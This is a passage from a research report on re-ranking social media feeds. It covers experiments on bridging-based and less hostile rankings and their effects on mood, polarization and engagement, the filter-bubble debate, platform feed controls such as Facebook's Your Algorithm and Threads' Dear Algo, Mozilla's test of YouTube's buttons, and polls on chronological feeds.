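Two of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge only re-ordered posts and comments, as Alexandria does. The first, "Uprank Bridging", averaged a post's scores for six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for bad qualities:

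score = average of the six good qualities − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Manipulation here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, while toxicity includes insults and threats. This is value-weighted ranking, but users can't change the weights. Scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged the three to avoid counting one quality three times. As a result, moral outrage has a weight of only −1/18, compared with 1/6 for reasoning. A hypothetical post that scores 0.9 on both and 0 on everything else gets 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so it still ranks above a neutral post. Someone who installed the tool mainly to escape outrage would have wanted different weights.

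The qualities closely resemble those behind MySky's "Constructive" slider, which makes this second ranking the nearest thing to a long test of that slider.

The other three rankings brought in posts from elsewhere. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied expectations about Democrats and Republicans, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. "Diverse Approval" replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted the average supporter of each party would find valuable. "Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, which could make up as much as 15% of a person's daily posts.

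The comparison group installed the same extension and waited the same half-second for the server, but saw the platform's own ranking. Participants did not know which group they were in. A difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to be a placebo effect.

Piccardi and colleagues changed less of the feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group in one experiment (727 people) and 23% more in the other (529 people).

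Brady and colleagues tested a feed they called "diversified extremity", which gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most. The algorithm also lowered toxic posts and was meant to favour constructive ones, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), although Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) presents it as making no judgement about content. One of *Nature*'s reviewers pointed out that people with this feed saw fewer constructive posts than people with the engagement feed. A formula can give a quality a positive weight and still show people less of it if other parts of the formula have the opposite effect.

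### Effects on mood, well-being and polarization

People felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer hostile posts. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed among the posts, they rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. In the survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the previous week, the differences were no longer significant.

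The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested for a more lasting benefit with a standard five-question measure of well-being, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm or rested over the past two weeks. Across the five rankings, the average change was −0.003 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread between people. The margin of error runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, so any effect of these feeds on people's general well-being was too small for them to notice.

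| Ranking | Well-being | Polarization | Experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 0.003 | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.006 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 0.013 | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.016 | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.003 | −0.027* | −0.038* |

(Changes are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 0.05 level.)

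This is the best evidence so far on lasting benefit, but the extension changed only a small part of most participants' social media use. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. On the desktop sites that the extension could change, active use averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Re-ranking feeds on phones too could have a larger effect on well-being, for better or worse.

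The change in polarization was small too. Stray and colleagues measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how comfortable they were with having friends in each. The combined measure fell by 0.027 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one about 51% of the time.

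On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, from about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, which makes the change equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. This is a rough figure because the thermometer result on its own narrowly misses statistical significance.

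Piccardi and colleagues found a slightly larger change in only a week. Seeing less hostility made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The change may have been larger partly because their participants had agreed to use X every day and only in the browser. They had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day, so the re-ranking affected far more of what they read.

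### Why a kinder feed can lead to worse reports

The result in the last column of the table is awkward for advocates of re-ranking. For each platform, participants reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which is a larger change than the one in polarization and has stronger statistical evidence.

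Stray and colleagues describe this in their abstract as an increase in negative experiences, and elsewhere as a reduction in positive ones. Either could lower the score, which combines two positive experiences with two negative ones. People may have come across more that upset them, or they may have learned less and felt less connected.

Most of the fall came from two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting people's beliefs can be unpleasant to read, and that posts from strangers displaced posts people valued. The last explanation fits less well, because Diverse Approval also replaced people's political posts with posts from strangers, and its score hardly moved. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it had no real chance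 to test the rankings on users and improve them first.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. People could answer only "yes", "no" or "not sure", which made the questions better at detecting new bad experiences than a reduction in existing ones. Someone whose new ranking cut the upsetting posts they saw in a fortnight from fifty to ten would still correctly answer "yes". But if the ranking added one distressing news story to a feed that was otherwise about gardening, that person's answer could change from "no" to "yes".

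The fall was also larger among Democrats (−0.050) than among other participants (−0.015). Democrats may have found extra political news especially upsetting because their candidate lost the election halfway through the experiment.

The two rankings that only re-ordered posts are the relevant ones for value-weighted ranking, and neither significantly changed people's reported experiences. The Add News results are still a reason for caution when designing a slider for informative posts. In the Alexandria trial, people raised "Knowledge, informativeness" more than any other value. Add News gave people more factual reporting, but their experience got slightly worse and their score on a news quiz did not improve. But they had not asked for news, and someone who turns up informative material may want astronomy rather than election coverage.

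Each week, Brady and colleagues asked participants whether they enjoyed using Bluesky, looked forward to it and intended to keep using it. After the election, people with the diversified feed gave higher ratings than people with the engagement feed. These ratings come close to measuring preference for the feed, although each person rated only one version.

This result needs some caution because Brady and colleagues had not planned enjoyment as a main outcome, and the difference that Northwestern University reports applies only to the weeks after the election. They also excluded people who completed fewer than five of the eight weekly surveys, which left out anyone who disliked a feed enough to give up early. They replaced missing answers with the average for that person's group, which makes the members of a group look more alike than they were and can make a difference between groups seem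 more certain. Their planned analyses gave similar results with looser exclusions.

### The cost in time and engagement

Platforms are unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives people away. Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced daily active use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by about 19 seconds on X. These changes are small in absolute terms, but they represent about 7% of the time people spent on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit and X.

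The paper presents these as averages for all five rankings, but they match its figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings almost to the last digit. A simple average of the five separate results would be about −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The published averages may therefore leave out three of the rankings by mistake. The separate results are more informative anyway:

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
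|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

(Changes are in minutes per day.)

The same formula that reduced the time people spent on Facebook increased time on X by nearly half a minute a day, or about 16%. The team says it does not know why. It concludes that a platform's own ranking does not always keep people longest, so a kinder feed need not hurt the company. But Diverse Approval, which was also meant to be kind, cut time on X by about a sixth, so designers would have to test each ranking on each platform.

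More time on a platform does not necessarily mean users are better off, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model. People may have stayed on X longer because they liked it better, or because they had to scroll further to find what they came for.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect would be small. The size of any effect is less certain than that. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. People shown more hostile posts had higher rates of both than the comparison group. These differences could be due to chance in an experiment of this size, but if the drop in likes is real, it is about a sixth, which a platform would not consider small.

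Brady and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how often people logged in. A platform can learn very little from this, because the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day. Participants could keep their assigned feed when the study ended, and the share who did would be a better sign of whether they liked it.

### How to test what choosing adds

Researchers could measure how much choosing adds to satisfaction by running the test with working and inert sliders over several months. People with inert sliders could get feeds ranked by other participants' weights. Both groups' feeds would then change by about the same amount, but only people with working sliders would get feeds that reflect their own choices.

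Such an experiment would have to be large. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 9,800 to detect one of 0.04. Stray and colleagues approached more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants, of whom only 3,739 completed the final survey.

User-chosen weights might produce larger effects than the rankings in these experiments. The researchers' rankings were mostly aimed at politics, which many people do not care about, whereas users who set their own weights can change whatever bothers them most. The effects might also be smaller, since many people do not adjust sliders.

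### The filter-bubble objection

Critics of user-chosen weights worry that people will use them to build a "filter bubble", a feed that mostly shows them what they already like or believe. Kolluri and colleagues are concerned about filter bubbles based on values, which could form even for a user who never thinks about politics.

Suppose a batch of 70 posts contains 35 from conservatives and 35 from liberals, and that 40% of the conservative posts and 20% of the liberal ones express tradition. If a user turns tradition down because they find such posts dull, 21 conservative posts and 28 liberal ones remain above the demoted posts. Conservatives wrote 50% of the whole batch but only 43% of these higher-ranked posts. If the user turns down three values with the same pattern, and posts express each value independently of the others, the conservative share falls to about 30%.

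The evidence on whether following people's wishes narrows their feeds is mixed. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings had fewer posts from political opponents, but the feeds that people arranged in Kim and colleagues' study did not become more one-sided.

It is less clear that a narrower feed makes people more hostile to the other side. Stray and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no effect on polarization, and a YouTube experiment in which short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had only limited effects. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people more posts from the other party reduced polarization in one field experiment and increased it in another. In their own experiment, people became warmer towards their opponents after the tool moved most hostile political posts far down the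 feed. That feed was narrower in one sense, but it was contempt that had been reduced, as it would be for a user who chose to see less hostility.

Challenging Stereotypes was designed to widen people's feeds by confronting them with surprising views. It worsened their reported experience and did not significantly reduce polarization.

Defenders of user-chosen weights reply that engagement ranking narrows feeds too. Piccardi and colleagues describe a suspected loop in which people engage with posts that fit their politics, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest, and it shows them more of the same. Engagement ranking can also narrow a feed to a few subjects and accounts. After the election, people with the engagement feed on Bluesky saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight, and a small number of extreme accounts got a disproportionate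 share of the attention.

But this reply has the same weakness as the objection. If the engagement loop made people much more polarized, switching them to a chronological feed should reduce polarization. It did not in experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. The case against either kind of narrowing therefore depends more on what people don't see than on proof that it makes them more hostile.

User-chosen weights may still do harm, because the two kinds of narrowing can add up. Turning down tradition in an extension demotes conservative posts in a pool that may already have contained few. Users can at least reverse a setting they chose, provided they know what it did. In the example above, the user would have no reason to connect the tradition slider with the missing conservatives unless the tool showed how the mix of sources had changed.

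## Feed controls in public use

Meta, TikTok and Substack have built feed controls into their own services, so many people can now adjust their feeds without installing a research extension. Nearly all of these controls apply to topics or formats rather than values. Meta's controls also combine users' requests with their behaviour, so a request can have less effect if the user's behaviour contradicts it.

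### What users can adjust

Facebook's control, Your Algorithm, shows users a list of interests that the company has inferred from their behaviour and lets them add or remove topics. On 13 October 2026, Facebook added a box where users can describe what they want in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The box applies to the main feed and to Reels, Facebook's short videos, and Meta says that recommendations "will update in real time".

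Facebook improved an older pair of buttons at the same time. Meta announced them in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) as "Show more" and "Show less", and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". When someone presses one, Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This is useful because pressing "Not interested" under a joke about an election could mean that the user is tired of the election, the comedian or jokes in general.

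Instagram has a control with the same name, which also starts from a list of topics based on the user's activity. According to Social Media Today, Instagram first tested it on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported the main-feed expansion in June and noted that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. This is a large omission because the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of accounts that users never decided to follow, as acknowledged in a post, apparently by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, that Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces in *Your Algorithm*.

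On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives examples of passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a television show they haven't caught up on. Users can also apply someone else's request to their own feed by reposting it. A newer version, "Your Algo", keeps requests private and lets users choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

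TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters. It warns that the topic settings do not remove a subject entirely, as Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*

Substack, a newsletter service with its own social feed, announced a set of dials for the feed on 14 October in *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026). Users can ask for more or less video, audio, long writing or community discussion. They can also adjust topics, mute words and have the service label AI-generated material.

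| Control | What the user adjusts | How the request relates to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics, or a request in the user's own words | Meta combines the two |
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics | The user edits a list that behaviour filled in |
| Threads, Dear Algo and Your Algo | Topics, in the user's own words | The request expires after a few days |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Topics | The setting changes how much appears but does not exclude the topic |
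| Substack, content preferences | Formats, topics and muted words | The announcement does not explain |

A list of topics can't replace a value slider. Someone who is tired of boasting can't get rid of it by removing a topic, because people boast about marathons, research grants and their children. Facebook's text box will accept a request for less boasting, but Hutchinson describes the box mainly as a way to add or remove interests, so it is unclear how well it handles tone. Instagram may come closer, as Mosseri has said that users will eventually be able to choose "moods, vibes, or content types", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*.

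### When a request conflicts with behaviour

Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, describes someone who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. Suppose this person asks Facebook to show less about it and, a few days later, spends 40 seconds on a post about a new treatment. The person could have lingered out of new interest, fear or a wish to check whether the post was true.

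Meta says that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals, Trattner reports, so Facebook does not treat the request as a rule. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, last updated in June 2026, pressing the older "Show less" button temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. The system also predicts how likely the user is to spend more time on a post, partly from how many seconds they have spent on earlier posts about each topic. The request therefore lowers the score of posts about the illness for a while, and the 40 seconds probably help to raise it.

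The subject can come back, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose posts about the illness start with a score of 50 and need more than 45 to appear near the top of the feed. "Show less" subtracts 32 points, and half of the remaining reduction wears off each week. The score also gains 5 points in each week when the user lingers on such a post.

| Reduction | Does the user linger? | At once | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | Back near the top |
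|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | No | 18 | 34 | 42 | 46 | Week 3 |
| Temporary | Every week | 18 | 39 | 52 | 61 | Week 2 |
| Permanent | Every week | 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 | Week 6 |

The temporary reduction wears off even if the user never looks at the subject again, although a real system would probably also learn from the posts they skipped. A permanent reduction lasts longer, but six weeks of lingering on the subject still outweigh it. Only a rule that excludes the subject regardless of its score would keep it out of the feed.

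Meta handles at least some typed requests much like the buttons, though the two may not work in exactly the same way. When a user adds a new interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Presumably the system has little record of how the user responds to that topic and needs to show some posts to find out.

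Threads relies more openly on users' behaviour to shape their feeds in the long run. A Dear Algo request lasts three days, and people who want a lasting change should interact with the new posts, according to a report from The Verge that Techyes reposted. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* describes the feature as a tool for momentary interests rather than for managing long-term preferences.

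Meta has a practical reason for combining what users ask for with what they do. When it launched the Facebook buttons, Meta (2022) explained that likes and other interactions generate billions of examples, whereas the buttons supplied far fewer. It therefore trained a model to predict people's preferences from the limited data and added the result to its existing ranking. Facebook now predicts how likely a user is to press "Show more", based partly on the posts where they pressed it in the past 180 days and on how often they watched a video for 30 seconds or more in the past month. Facebook thus estimates what people would ask for partly from what they watched, even though the buttons could have been used to correct that evidence.

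A better argument for mixing is that requests go out of date and people forget they made them. Someone who asked for less election news in November may want it back when the next campaign starts. Another is that a strict rule hides any post wrongly labelled as matching a request, while with a lower score the post can still appear.

Trattner accepts that a general "show less" can remain adaptive if users know what it means, but he argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it. Asking for a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and the control should make clear which one the user has chosen. He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to know what will replace it in the feed.

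This argument is persuasive for pauses and removals. A person who lingers on a subject they have rejected may be doing what they wanted help to stop, like the smoker in Brown's essay who accepts every cigarette. Time limits address most of the concern about old requests. The argument is weaker for a vague request such as "less depressing news", because the platform has to guess what the request covers and may need to watch what the user does to improve its guess.

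Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but Trattner points out that personalization then starts again from their later interactions, so the same habits can bring back the same kinds of recommendations.

Meta has some firmer controls. Its *User Control*, from March 2026, lists options to hide suggested posts that contain chosen words, pause suggested posts in the feed for 30 days and choose whether to receive political recommendations. The person in Trattner's example could add the name of the illness to their hidden words. Lingering on other posts should not weaken that filter, but the filter would miss posts that describe the illness without naming it and would also hide a suggested post about someone's recovery.

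Research tools handle conflicts between users' settings and their behaviour differently. In Alexandria, a slider set to −1 stays there until the user moves it, however long they spend on the posts they chose to rank lower. Their behaviour can still affect which posts X supplies. MySky's engagement slider lets users decide how much their predicted reactions affect the ranking.

### How many people use adjustable feeds

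MySky has more than 60,000 daily active users, according to DiResta and Kramer. That is a large audience compared with the trials of similar tools, but it includes people who leave the sliders alone and get the ranking that MySky's builders chose. In the MovieLens and popularity-slider experiments, 25% to 30% of people used the controls. If a similar share of MySky's daily users had ever changed a setting, that would be 15,000 to 18,000 people. The true number could be higher, since people who choose an adjustable feed are probably more likely to adjust it.

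Library of Values, a browser extension that re-ranks Twitter feeds by the values in posts, is at the other extreme, with one user shown on its Chrome Web Store page in June 2026. Jahanbakhsh's *Library of Values* lists the extension as version 0.0.3, last updated in September 2024.

More people may want such a tool than use it. Research teams usually recruit participants directly and have little reason to advertise an extension after a study ends. Someone also has to maintain it and pay for the language model that reads the posts. The contrast with MySky reflects promotion, upkeep and ease of access more than demand for value weights.

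Extensions also don't work in phone apps. A platform's terms of service can forbid software that collects posts automatically, and a redesign of its website can suddenly break an extension. MySky avoids these problems because it runs as a feed on Bluesky, whose underlying technology lets outsiders build feeds. DiResta and Stray hope to bring it to other platforms, where they may not be as free to build feeds.

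Platforms can put controls in their own apps, but users still have to find them and bother to use them. Social Media Today predicts that "people won't use" Instagram's control. Instagram seems to recognize the problem. In June 2026, Mosseri showed prototypes that would open the control when users pull down on the feed or swipe up on a Reel, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Easier access may help, but as Trattner notes, people who never open the settings still need safe defaults.

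Plain language reduces the effort of each request. Trattner's example, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", is much easier to type than to set in a menu. But requests expire quickly, so users have to repeat them. A Threads user who wants less stressful news all year would have to ask about 52 times if each request lasted the full seven days, and about 120 times if each lasted three. Copying somebody else's request saves time only if that person wanted the same thing.

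Publishing a request can also be uncomfortable. The Bonsai participant who hesitated even to write down that they wanted to see less about a political conflict would probably find a public Dear Algo post harder. The private version may therefore attract people with more sensitive requests.

Companies also differ in what they gain when users get what they ask for. Substack says its app brought writers nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions in six months, more than half of them directly from its Notes feed. A reader who starts paying for a writer can be worth more to Substack than one who scrolls for another hour, so the company has less reason to resist controls that shorten sessions, provided people still subscribe. Those figures predate the dials, so they aren't evidence that the dials work.

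### Whether the platforms' controls work

*Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested whether YouTube's controls do what they promise, which adoption figures would not show. The study was run by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. More than 20,000 volunteers installed an extension that added a button for rejecting a video. When a volunteer clicked the button, the extension sent YouTube a particular kind of feedback or none at all, depending on the volunteer's group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group.

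| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in similar recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have received 20 similar videos would still get about 18 after pressing "Not interested", and about 11 after rejecting the channel. The most effective option was the one most like a rule, with a clear object and instruction. These results are four years old and cover single videos on one platform, so they don't measure how well Facebook or Instagram handles a written request today.

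Outsiders still know little about the newer controls. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the feed controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) summarizes his findings. Moy identified nine common types of control but found that they vary widely between platforms and are quite limited. He also found little understanding of how platforms label content or how the controls change people's feeds. He did not survey teenagers, so his review cannot show how many use these controls or feel better as a result.

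Trattner proposes testing corrections over time. Researchers would check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand the feed that replaces the old one.

A feed control's effect should be measured against what similar users see without it. Suppose a group of users asks for less about an election, and the subject falls from 10% of their posts to 4% over the following month. If it also falls to 5% among similar users who made no request, because the election is over, the control accounts for only one of the six percentage points. Randomly choosing whose requests to send, as Mozilla did with feedback, would separate the control's effect from that of the election ending.

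A control that passed such a test might still not make anyone happier. Trattner says these tests would show whether controls work as promised, not whether resets reduce polarization or improve mental health. Users' own impressions wouldn't establish whether a control works either, because people in the placebo experiments readily explained away a broken slider.

### The demand for chronological feeds

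Many people might prefer a simpler change, a chronological feed. In a 2026 poll of Americans, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

A poll can show how people feel about the idea of a chronological feed, but not whether they would enjoy the posts in one. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people rated chronological posts slightly lower than those from the engagement timeline. People may also mean different things by "chronological". Some may want the newest posts first, while others may mainly want to see their friends' posts again, in any order. The Next Web reports that Instagram users still ask for a chronological feed of people they follow,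 which combines the two. Instagram already has such a view, but users have to switch to it.

The result for heavy users has several possible explanations. People who like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on social media, or the feeds may keep people there longer, and those people may gradually come to like them. Heavy users may also have given the algorithm more data about their tastes and so get better posts. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

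Heavy users' preferences can help explain why a company and its users might disagree about which feed is popular. Suppose a fifth of people are heavy users who each spend four times as long on social media as other people do, so that they account for half of all time spent. For YouGov's totals to hold, the other four-fifths must prefer chronological feeds by about 48% to 21.5%. Chronological feeds lead by 20 points when each person counts equally, but by only about 10 points when people's views are weighted by their hours of use.

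The poll also didn't offer an algorithm that users can adjust. Someone who chose the chronological feed may have wanted to avoid engagement ranking and seen no other way to do so. That person might welcome value weights, or might distrust any kind of ranking.

European law guarantees a version of the choice that YouGov offered. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires designated very large platforms to provide, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations and any ways to influence them. If there are several ranking options, users must be able to choose and change them directly. A platform could probably meet both duties by offering an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one, without sliders. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting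 minors go further by recommending that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but Trattner notes that the Commission draws on them when assessing whether platforms comply with their duty to protect children.
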